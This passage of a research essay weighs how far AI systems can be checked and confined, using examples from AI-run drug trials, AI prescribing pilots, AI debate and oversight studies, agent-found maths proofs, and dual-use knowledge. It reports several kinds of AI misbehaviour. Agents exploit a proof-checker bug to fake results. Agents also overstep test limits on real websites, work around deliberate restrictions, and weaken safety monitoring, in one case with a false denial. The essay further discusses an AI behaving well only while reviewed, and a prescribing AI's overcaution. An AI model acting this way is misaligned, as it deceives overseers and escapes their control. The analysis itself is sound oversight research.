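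Researchers then gave the drug to 78 healthy volunteers to check that it was safe, and later to a small group of patients. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports how much air patients could force out of their lungs after a deep breath, which normally declines as the disease gets worse. Patients on 60 mg a day gained an average of 98 millilitres, while those on a placebo lost 20. But the true average change could plausibly have been anywhere from a gain of 11 to 186 millilitres on the drug, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 on the placebo.

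The drug therefore looked about 119 millilitres better than the placebo. Combining the two margins of error in the usual way gives a range from about 11 millilitres worse to 248 better, so the result was encouraging but could have been luck. The data on quality of life were largely inconclusive, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea. Reasoning about TNIK could not have replaced a larger trial. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so cutting it to a third takes nine times as many patients.

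Alex Zhavoronkov, chief executive of Insilico Medicine, the company behind the drug, said that AI greatly speeds up the work before a company has a candidate drug, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Insilico gave the first patient a dose in the Phase 3 trial in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks each. According to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), the company expects the last patient to join in November 2028 and the first results to come in December 2029, with approval possible in September 2030.

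Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the whole process will take almost eleven years if everything goes to plan. The 18 months in which AI found the target and the drug candidate make up about 14% of that. Even if AI had done this work instantly, the rest would still take more than nine years. Recruiting patients takes up about two-thirds of the time between the first dose and the first results, because each of the roughly 50 hospitals and clinics will enrol only about one patient every four months. Better recruitment could save a lot of time, but each patient would still need 52 weeks of treatment.

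At least half of the patients diagnosed when the trial began will probably die before rentosertib could be approved. The trial is being run because nobody is sure that the drug works, though someone who was sure would find this wait intolerable.

A trial also tests only what it was designed to test. This one won't show what rentosertib does to people who take it for ten years, or whether it helps with other diseases. Zhavoronkov predicts that TNIK could play a part in more than 60 conditions, and his ultimate aim is to treat ageing. Each claim would need its own evidence. For ageing, researchers would have to wait decades to see whether people lived longer, or trust a quicker measure, such as a blood test, that might mislead them.

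### Building up a record

When an AI makes the same kind of decision many times, people can check the early ones closely and the later ones less often. Utah is testing this in a pilot where the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. According to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, clinicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI can approve others in that class by itself. After that, they check samples.

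A second pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further by letting an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions. It lasts a year and covers only acne treatments that patients put on their skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews each decision afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

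Only the renewals pilot has published results so far. In its first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of the cases. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these.

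In 100 typical cases, then, the AI would recommend about two renewals that neither physician supported and refuse about nine that a physician would have allowed. That balance is reassuring in a system that renews prescriptions. The 97% figure is generous, though, because the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, and so could approve a doubtful renewal but not overturn an approved one. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and they judged whether each decision looked appropriate, which is easier to measure than whether patients did well. The state has begun an independent review.

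A few hundred cases without a serious mistake can rule out only fairly high error rates. If 250 renewals contain no serious mistake, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1.2%. A clean record with Nolla's first 100 patients would rule out only rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a mistake. The uncertainty left by a few hundred cases is probably acceptable for acne cream, which is one reason to start with it, but it would not be acceptable for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

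The record also covers only the version of the system that produced it. Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune its AI to approve more renewals now that physicians have found it overly cautious. That may well help patients, but nobody could rely on the old figures to judge how often the new version makes mistakes. A doctor's record can go out of date too, but more slowly, because nobody can adjust a doctor's judgment overnight.

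An AI with harmful aims could behave well during the review period and badly later. Random checks make this harder, because the system can't predict which decisions someone will review. They work only if the reviewer can recognise a bad decision, as a physician usually can with a prescription renewal. The Utah Medical Licensing Board was not persuaded that the state had been careful enough, and in April it called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, which it had learned about only after the system was live. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group.

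### Setting one AI against another

A reviewer who would never find a flaw may still recognise it when someone points it out. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a bug in a program. Programmers often miss bugs, but if a language model identifies the faulty line and an input that makes the program fail, a programmer can quickly check the claim. This partly answers Wentworth, since the reviewer no longer has to know what to look for.

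Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei built a method on this idea in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, who decides which was more truthful and helpful. The winner gets the reward, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes and lies. If the malaria plan had a hidden danger, the opposing debater would have a strong incentive to mention it.

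Two debaters can help a judge settle a question that would take too long to investigate directly. For example, one debater says that 1,024 payments add up to $50,000, and the other says they don't. The judge asks the first debater for the totals of the two halves of the list and checks that these add up to $50,000. If they do but the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves' totals must be wrong too. The opponent picks a half whose total is wrong, the first debater splits that half in two, and so on. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single payment, which the judge looks up.

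In general, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the very large class that interactive proofs also cover. As with interactive proofs, the questions must have exact logical answers. A judge can look up a payment, but an argument about pensions may end in disagreement over how much weight to give to fairness between generations, which the judge cannot look up.

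Real debaters also have limited ability. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this by presenting an argument with, for example, 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false step. A random guess would find it only one time in 1,000. The judge then sees a detailed argument opposed only by a vague objection.

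In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability of each, so it can express doubt without locating the error. They prove that an honest debater can win under certain conditions, one of which is that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Long-range plans may often violate that condition. Small events can determine whether a war starts, and a slightly different estimate for each of them could reverse the answer.

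Experiments have given debate some support. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Without a debate, human judges were right 60% of the time and language-model judges 48%. With a debate, these figures rose to 88% and 76%. The debaters knew more than the judges, though they weren't necessarily more intelligent, and they could quote the story to support their claims. Debaters arguing about a pension reform would have no complete text like this to quote.

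*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, deals more directly with differences in ability. The researchers measured how well weaker language models could oversee stronger ones in several games, then estimated how often oversight would succeed at different gaps in ability. They expressed the gaps in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players, on which a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91% against the weaker one. At that gap, overseers would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate and 10.0% of the time when they had to find a backdoor that the stronger model had hidden in computer code. These estimates already allow overseers to work up through models of intermediate strength, and they are even lower for stronger systems.

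Debate worked far better than searching for a backdoor, but 51.7% is hardly better than a coin toss. The result comes from particular games with the models of the time, and better rules might improve the odds. Still, it weakens the hope that debate alone will let people oversee systems far more capable than themselves. Language models that grade other models' answers have a similar weakness, since they catch the mistakes of weak models more easily than those of strong ones.

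A debate takes only computing time and the judge's attention, so it is much cheaper than a Phase 3 trial. But the debaters can only use what is already known or what they can work out. Even two brilliant AIs debating in 2021 could not have proved how often rentosertib would harm the liver, because too few people had taken the drug. At best, they could have agreed on which trial would settle the question.

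Human experts already hold long public debates, which don't always settle the question. One reader of Wentworth's post found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily checked answers. Wentworth thinks this dispute could be tested, but that it would take a lot of work because someone would have to investigate many different products in depth.

### Teaching people what the AI knows

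People could also become better judges by learning from the AI. The best evidence for this is *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the study by Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. AlphaZero represents every chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that were stronger along a line of play AlphaZero preferred than along one it had considered and rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.

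The researchers then removed concepts that were unlikely to teach people something new. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, saw the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones.

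The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. If each player's score were equally likely to rise or fall by luck, all four would rise one time in 16. We also can't infer much from the study about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers deliberately chose concepts that seemed teachable. The players were some of the best in the world, and an ordinary club player might have learned nothing from the same positions, just as a minister might learn nothing from an AI's model of the economy.

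Chess also made it easy to check the answers. AlphaZero plays so well that a puzzle solution matching its move is probably good. If an AI taught economists new ideas about pensions, they could learn its way of thinking well enough to predict its recommendations perfectly without anyone knowing whether those recommendations were good.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2019) that for some decisions of a very capable AI system, no explanation can be both fully accurate and comprehensible to people. Suppose a bank's AI decides on loans by weighing 1,000 factors. A letter that mentions only the applicant's income and missed payments is easy to understand, but it leaves out 998 factors. A list of all 1,000 weights and how they interact would be accurate, but nobody could understand it.

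Simplifying the explanation doesn't help if every factor matters. If a short rule gave the right result in every case, the bank could use the rule instead of the AI. If the rule matches the AI in 95% of cases, the other 5% may include the cases where the AI has noticed something that people would miss, as well as its worst mistakes. A reader of the short explanation can't tell the insights from the mistakes.

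Yampolskiy's argument is convincing for decisions that depend on many small considerations. A foreign policy recommendation might combine weak evidence from thousands of reports, none of which matters much alone. But a system can use an incomprehensible process and still reach an answer that people can understand, as Anthropic's model did with the invariant subspace problem. Similarly, an AI could tell biologists the unknown fact about mosquito immunity that its gene drive depends on, and they could test that fact directly.

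The chess study is compatible with Yampolskiy's claim, because the grandmasters improved without a complete explanation of AlphaZero's play. A partial understanding may be enough to catch some mistakes, and people often rely on partial explanations from one another. But a deceptive AI could choose which parts of an explanation to leave out.

### Decisions that come only once

Suppose a government asks an AI whether to join a military alliance. There is only one such country and it can choose only once, so no trial could compare joining with staying out. The AI has no record of similar decisions from which to estimate how often it is wrong. Two AIs could debate the question and might expose some bad arguments, but the outcome could depend on who leads a neighbouring country in 20 years, which nobody knows. Ministers could learn to reason about alliances as the AI does and still be unable to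 tell whether its reasoning is good. They would also have to decide how much risk of war to accept in exchange for independence, and they may disagree about that even if they agree on every fact.

Giving the AI more freedom wouldn't make its recommendation easier to judge. A system free to act might get a better result by gathering more information or influencing the neighbouring country itself, but the ministers would then have to judge its actions as well as its recommendation. In cases like this, the lack of a reliable check makes both limited and unlimited systems less useful.

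Many policies are more like treatments, because a government can try them in some places first and measure how much is lost by limiting the AI. A health service could divide 300 towns at random into three groups and give each group the same budget to reduce deaths from heart disease. In the first group, local staff would make the plans. In the second, local staff would choose among plans suggested by an AI that could only advise, and a second AI would criticise each plan. In the third, the AI would carry out its own plans, subject to the same laws. The health service would set the measure of success in advance and count deaths over the next five years.

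If the towns with an AI adviser did clearly better than those without AI, a limited system would have helped with a problem that no quick check can settle. If the towns where the AI acted did better still, the difference would measure the benefit lost by limiting the AI to advice. If the advised towns did not do clearly better than those without AI, researchers would need to find out why. The local staff might have misjudged the AI's best plans and rejected them, or the AI might have had no good plans to offer. To tell which, researchers could screen the rejected plans for danger, pick some of the safe ones at random, and try them in other towns.

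Nobody can run such an experiment on alliances. The nearest substitute would be to have officials answer thousands of questions about foreign affairs whose answers will be known within a year, such as whether two countries will sign a treaty. Only some of the officials would get help from debating AIs. If the help made no difference, or stopped working as the debaters became more capable, we would have little reason to trust the same method with a thirty-year strategy. Even if it worked well, the officials would still have to guess whether skill at predicting the next year carries over to the next thirty.

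## Do the hardest problems need broad systems that act freely?

People can check an answer only after some system has found it. Advocates of single-field systems think these systems can find answers as well as broadly trained ones can, and advocates of oracles think a system can find them without much freedom to act. Developers have tested parts of both claims, but few tests changed only one thing at a time.

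### A programming specialist and its general successor

Programming contests allow an unusually close comparison between specialised and general systems, because one company built both and a computer marks the answers. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1, a general-purpose reasoning model with a rating of 1,673 on Codeforces, a website that hosts such contests. OpenAI turned o1 into a specialist called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Extra training on hard programming problems raised the rating to 1,807. Engineers then designed a procedure to choose among thousands of attempts by running the programs on test inputs, grouping those that gave the same outputs and ranking the groups. This raised the rating to 2,214.

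At the olympiad, o1-ioi worked under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600 and finished near the middle of the field. A gold medal took about 360. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general model, with the same limit on submissions, and it scored 396. Its Codeforces rating was 2,724. The only rule for choosing o3's submissions was to take the 50 attempts that had used the most computation. During training, o3 had developed its own way of checking its work. It wrote a slow, simple program and compared the results with those of its faster solution.

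Advantages other than breadth may explain o3's better result. It was newer, OpenAI had trained it with much more computation, and the version that attempted the olympiad problems had seen fresher data. The comparison also lacks a pure specialist, since o1-ioi was a general model with special training on top. It scored 541 rating points above o1, the general model it came from, and 510 below o3. OpenAI didn't test o3 with the same specialisation.

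It might have helped. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) took a general model that anyone can download and gave it a procedure much like o1-ioi's, again grouping programs by how they behaved. The model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. General models have also kept improving without such help. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports a Codeforces rating of 3,455 for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, more than 700 points above o3.

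### Olympiad mathematics

Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024, DeepMind tried two specialised systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems: AlphaProof, which wrote proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handled geometry. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants get nine hours in all. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) notes that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The model scored 35 points, working from the problems in ordinary English and within the contestants' time limit.

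The 2024 and 2025 problems were different, and the 2025 model benefited from another year's research. The specialist AlphaProof also had an advantage over the general model, Deep Think, because Lean had confirmed AlphaProof's proofs, while human judges had to mark Deep Think's. AlphaGeometry 2 contained a language model based on Gemini, so even in 2024 the specialists relied partly on general training.

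By 2026, Aarhus University was describing the strongest mathematical systems as agents built on general language models, whether they wrote in Lean or in ordinary prose. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, includes one system that gives a general-purpose coding agent access to Lean without training it to write proofs. Other developers in the survey still train their provers specifically for that task.

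The older specialised systems have become tools for general ones. *AI Co-Mathematician* presents a DeepMind system that scored 48% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. According to AI Beat (2026), the system can use AlphaProof for formal proofs and AlphaEvolve, another specialised system, to search for algorithms. Google DeepMind (2026) is also testing AlphaFold as a tool for Co-Scientist, a general system that proposes and ranks scientific hypotheses. Drexler expected this division of labour. It keeps the specialised systems useful, but a broad system now controls them.

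### Where specialists still lead

Co-Scientist calls on AlphaFold because a specialized system still predicts protein structures better than a language model could by itself. Specialized systems also do better at chess. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, while the best chess programs have ratings above 3,600, although the programs are rated on a separate list, from games against one another. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that Carlsen isn't good at chess compared with computers, and that writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer particularly difficult.

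Weather forecasting is the most useful of these examples. DeepMind's GenCast (2024) learned from about 40 years of weather records. In tests on later weather, it beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of 1,320 measures, and it produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. The European system simulates the physics of the atmosphere, so this result shows that a narrow AI can beat the best earlier method. It doesn't show that a narrow AI would beat a general AI given the same records.

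Each of these fields has plentiful data in its own form and a known structure that designers can build in. The data might be board positions, atomic coordinates, or wind and pressure at points around the globe. A chess program never has to consider an illegal move, and a weather model can treat neighbouring patches of air as influencing each other more than distant ones. Programming and mathematics have plentiful text instead, and they share many concepts. A model that learns to reason by cases in one can use the same skill in the other, and in law or medicine. Broad training should therefore help most where people have written down what they know, and narrow training where the knowledge is in measurements that few people could interpret.

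A general system can also use a chess program, or write one, so it can still do the task even though a specialized system is better at it. But that lead means someone who only wants to play chess or forecast the weather doesn't need the general system.

### What built-in assumptions do

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, think specialists should generally outperform generalists. They rely partly on "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method of learning is best for every problem. Suppose each of four switches is on or off, and a learner sees three of them and has to guess the fourth. If all arrangements are equally likely, the fourth switch is on half the time whatever the first three show, so every rule for guessing is right half the time. The rule "the fourth matches the third" does better only if neighbouring switches tend to agree, and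 it does correspondingly worse if they tend to differ.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that any claim about general learning has to assume some range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that a system with finite energy will do each task less well as it spreads that energy over more of them. They find the same pattern in biology, where a species suited to many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them.

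The theorems don't support so strong a conclusion, because they average over every possible task, and nearly all of those are as patternless as the 16 arrangements of switches. People want help with a tiny, unusual selection of those tasks, which share language, logic and the laws of physics. A system could handle all of these and still make strong assumptions about the world. We need experiments to find out whether training a system on chemistry helps or harms its mathematics.

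Goldfeder and colleagues don't want systems to stay narrow either. They want AI that can quickly learn to outdo people at any important task, including tasks people can't do at all. Such a system might only play chess today but learn virology next month, so its current narrowness would do little to contain it.

According to Genewein and colleagues, built-in assumptions reduce the number of possibilities a system has to search, so it needs less data, but they usually limit how well it can ever do "on general task distributions". More computing power can't lift that limit.

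A simple example shows both effects. Two programs learn how a metal's strength depends on its temperature. One can fit only a straight line, but the true relationship bends slightly, so this program's average error after $n$ measurements is $4 + 10/n$. The other can fit any shape, and its average error is $100/n$. After 10 measurements, the straight-line program is ahead, with an error of 5 against 10. After 100, its error is 4.1 and the other program's is 1. The straight-line program's error stays above 4 however many measurements it gets.

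If the relationship were a straight line, the 4 would disappear and the first program would stay ahead. So an assumption limits a system only where the assumption is false. A chess program loses nothing at chess by assuming the rules. Genewein and colleagues accept that on a fixed set of tests, a specialised method may beat even AIXI, their theoretical ideal of general intelligence. AIXI is certain to win only as the set of tests grows broader.

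For problems that nobody has solved, the difficulty is knowing which assumptions are true. The rules of Go are certain, but researchers may be mistaken about how tumours start, and a cancer model built on that mistake would be limited by it just as they are.

### A proof that drew on another field

A number theory result from December 2026 shows how much breadth one hard problem needed. A whole number splits into primes in only one way, so 6 is only 2 × 3. This fails in some larger number systems, such as the numbers of the form $a + b\sqrt{-5}$, where 6 is also $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$. Each such system has a finite "class group" that measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

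In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how these groups would vary. One of their predictions concerns the elements $x$ with $5x = 0$, meaning that five copies of $x$ add up to zero. Every group has at least one such element, zero itself, and the number in a group is always 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5. If the square root is of a negative number, they predicted an average of exactly 2 such elements per group. This would happen if, for example, a quarter of the groups had five and the rest had one.

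Mathematicians proved the corresponding statement for 3 in 1971, but for 5 they couldn't even show that the average had an upper limit. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, recounts the history. The best result, from 2000, allowed the average to grow roughly as the fourth root of the size of the number systems under study. For sizes up to a trillion, it allows an average of about 1,000 instead of 2.

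Cogentic, a Google system that runs many agents on an internal version of Gemini 4, reached the answer in stages. It first bounded the growth by a power of a logarithm, then showed that the average has a limit, and finally proved that the limit is 2. One of its main ideas was to replace $5x = 0$ with the pair $2x = y$ and $2y = -x$. Doubling the first equation gives $4x = 2y = -x$, so $5x = 0$, but each equation in the pair is simpler. This let Cogentic adapt geometry that mathematicians had used for the case of 3.

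It still had to show that many error terms cancel out. For this it used homogeneous dynamics, the study of how certain spaces of regular grids change under repeated transformations. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, notes that this tool rarely appears in this area of number theory. A system that knew only the usual methods for class groups would probably have missed it.

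So the proof required broad knowledge, but as far as anyone can tell only of mathematics. Nothing in it depends on biology or law. Gemini 4 was trained on those subjects too, which may have improved its reasoning in ways the proof doesn't show. To find out, a developer could train two models with the same computing budget, one on mathematics alone and the other on everything, and give both the same open problems. Nobody has published such a test with models this strong.

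### How freely Cogentic worked

Cogentic's agents had a good deal of freedom, all of it intellectual. According to 新智元, a coordinator divides work on the problem among separate agents, which pursue different approaches in parallel. Some reviewers look for faults in each draft, while others compare all the drafts from a round to find shared mistakes. The reviewers treat every step as wrong until it is proved. If they reject a draft, Cogentic can still take a sound intermediate result from it, check it again and add it to a permanent record, which also lists dead ends. The coordinator manages the work but may not favour any answer or approach.

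Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at DeepMind and Concordia University, worked with the system. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes the discovery to Cogentic "under Pagano's guidance", but Pagano understood the central idea only after the system had completed the proof. He then turned the idea into a method for any odd prime and gave the method to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem, write a second paper, 70 pages long, and improve the known bound for 7.

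The system doesn't always need such a partner. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a week earlier, the system had written six papers with no human involvement after the initial prompt. One of them gives a faster proven method for factoring whole numbers. In the work on class groups, human help seems to have mattered most after the first proof, when Pagano saw how widely the idea could apply.

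### Ten thousand agents and one equation

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026, OpenAI set an internal model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and on several easier problems. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that such a fluid can reach infinite speeds with no outside force.

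OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems, told them about the Euler result, and switched them to a better-trained version of the model once it was available. Groups worked on different versions of the question, some trying to prove that fluids always behave smoothly and others that they don't. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. About 88 hours after the launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof that a smooth outside force can make the fluid blow up. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

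The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars". Credit is in dispute because the effort began after rumours about work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before it was released, but that it can't rule out that data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models.

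Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents chose their own steps, but people chose the problem and decided where to put the effort.

| Freedom | Did the agents have it? | Did the problem require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing their own approach | Yes, with some steering by staff | Yes, because nobody knew a method that would work |
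| Running programs | Yes | Yes for the Lean check, otherwise unknown |
| Reading the web | Only a stored copy | Unknown |
| Sending messages to each other | Yes, within their group | Unknown |
| Acting on outside systems | No, because OpenAI kept them isolated | No |

The need for the web is hard to judge because the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in training. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia, an earlier DeepMind agent, scored 95.1% on olympiad-level proofs without internet access. A research proof, however, may depend on a theorem in an obscure paper. Luong and Mirrokni explain that Aletheia searches the web when it does research, partly to avoid citing results that don't exist. A stored copy of the web would serve this purpose almost as well, and an agent can't change someone else's website by reading a copy.

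We also don't know how much the messages helped. The 10,000 agents were copies of one general model, not specialists in different subjects. Genewein and colleagues write that groups like this often gain efficiency from working in parallel rather than from any real division of expertise. If that was true here, 10,000 agents that never communicated might also have found the proof, perhaps after more repetition. But the winning group had received ideas from other groups, which suggests that communication helped.

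From the outside, the system worked much like an oracle. People put in a question and got back a text that a machine could check. Inside, thousands of agents chose their own steps towards a goal. People who think the hardest problems need agents can cite this internal freedom, while those who think these problems don't require AI to act on the world can cite the fact that the system returned a text. The two sides therefore disagree partly about where to draw the system's boundary, but containment depends mainly on that boundary holding.

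Mathematics is the easiest subject for a confined system, because everything an agent needs can fit inside a computer. In other sciences, a system that has learned only human concepts may be unable to get beyond them. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern language model on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. AI may therefore have to test its ideas on the physical world, though people could carry out the experiments, as they would for Scientist AI.

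### More agents without better checking

Extra freedom and agents help little if the system can't tell good work from bad. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) recorded three full runs of a system in which language models both wrote proofs for an open problem and judged them. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. Three models had to agree before the system accepted a proof, but in 10 of 12 verification attempts, one of them returned an error or an unreadable answer. The system counted this as a failure to approve, so it could not have accepted even a correct proof in those attempts.

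When the judges did work, one approved three attempts that another rejected, and all three claimed to solve the open problem. With the lenient judge alone, the system would have announced a solution three times. It also saved intermediate results that looked useful. Of the 93 it saved, 24 came from rejected arguments and were stored without the reasons for the rejection, so later agents could build on claims that a reviewer had already refuted. Cogentic guards against this by checking a rescued result again before recording it.

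Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which the freedom to exchange messages helped a group of agents solve problems but also helped them fake solutions. The agents took part in a simulated conference and tried to prove harder and harder conjectures. When progress slowed, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. Other agents learned of the trick and used it on other unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no means of stopping the cheating. With a sound checker, the developers could have had the benefit of the agents' communication without the faked proofs.

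### Actions nobody asked for

In 2026, AI developers disclosed many cases of agents doing things that their tasks didn't require. Some Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic says the models only tried to solve the exercises, never hid what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. But when researchers edited the record of one test to make it clearer that it wasn't a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 continued the attack despite acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

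Companies reported more cases in the autumn. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent had breached an Australian government health data portal. OpenAI then described two more cases, according to ABC News, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of those agents falsely denied having done so.

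These incidents are mainly evidence about safety, but they are also relevant to how much freedom a task needs. The cybersecurity exercises were supposed to take place in a closed environment, so the models could have attempted them without the live internet. When Claude worked around a restriction, stopping would have left at most one task unfinished. Claude showed the persistence that MIRI considers essential for long and difficult problems, but used it to get around a block that people had set deliberately.

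Anthropic's suspension reduces the risk of accidents during testing, but it may also limit what the company learns about the accidents its customers will have on live websites. Its evaluations can use stored pages, as OpenAI's mathematical agents did, but a stored page can't show how a model behaves when it fills in a real form or meets a real login screen.

### Removing one freedom at a time

To settle how much freedom matters, a developer could give the same model the same problems many times, removing one freedom in each condition and keeping total computation fixed. Partial versions of this experiment already exist. The AI co-mathematician scored 48% on a hard mathematics test, while the Gemini model inside it scored 19% alone. AI Beat attributes the difference to the system built around the model, including parallel lines of work, reviewers and a lasting record. But all of these changed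 at once, and the full system probably used far more computation on each problem, so nobody can tell which of these differences mattered.

At the programming olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no procedure for choosing among them, the same model scored 362, just enough for gold. The only extra freedom was that it could check more attempts with the official marking program. This gives no power over the outside world, and an oracle confined to one computer could have the same freedom if the marking program was on that computer.

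In mathematics, a full test might use 400 problems the model has never seen, each with a formal statement so that Lean can check the results. One condition would allow everything the Navier–Stokes agents had. Each of the others would remove the stored web pages, the ability to run programs other than Lean, the messages between agents, the lasting record or the human steering. A drop from 50% solved to 40% could easily be luck with only 100 problems, but probably not with 400.

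Removing one freedom at a time could still mislead, because one freedom may substitute for another. Suppose the model solves 60% of the problems with both web pages and programs, 58% without the web pages and 57% without the programs, but only 30% without either. A researcher who removed one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. A thorough test would try every combination, which for five freedoms means $2^5 = 32$ combinations.

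If the model solved nearly as many problems with nothing but Lean and time to think, people could confine mathematical AI very tightly and lose little. If it solved far fewer, they would know which freedoms to allow and guard. A run like the one on Navier–Stokes costs millions of dollars, so developers would have to start with easier problems. Google (2026) reports that teams of agents on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a general model, solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and problems like those might be a good place to start. But a freedom that makes no difference on these problems could still be essential on one that takes 10,000 agents.

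## Can useful ability be separated from dangerous ability?

Developers can limit what a model knows as well as what it may do. Removing knowledge barely reduces a model's usefulness if its good uses don't require that knowledge. A model that forecasts the weather, for example, doesn't need to know about nerve agents. Other knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both helpful and harmful uses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the examples of virology, which helps people make vaccines but could help someone design a deadly pathogen, and computer security, which helps people both patch flaws and exploit them.

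Most companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate programs to screen questions and answers. These safeguards leave the knowledge in the model, and a user may still be able to extract it with a clever enough prompt. Researchers have also tried to make finished models "unlearn" a subject, but a little further training on that subject usually restores the knowledge. Several groups have therefore tried to keep the model from learning the subject in the first place.

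### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

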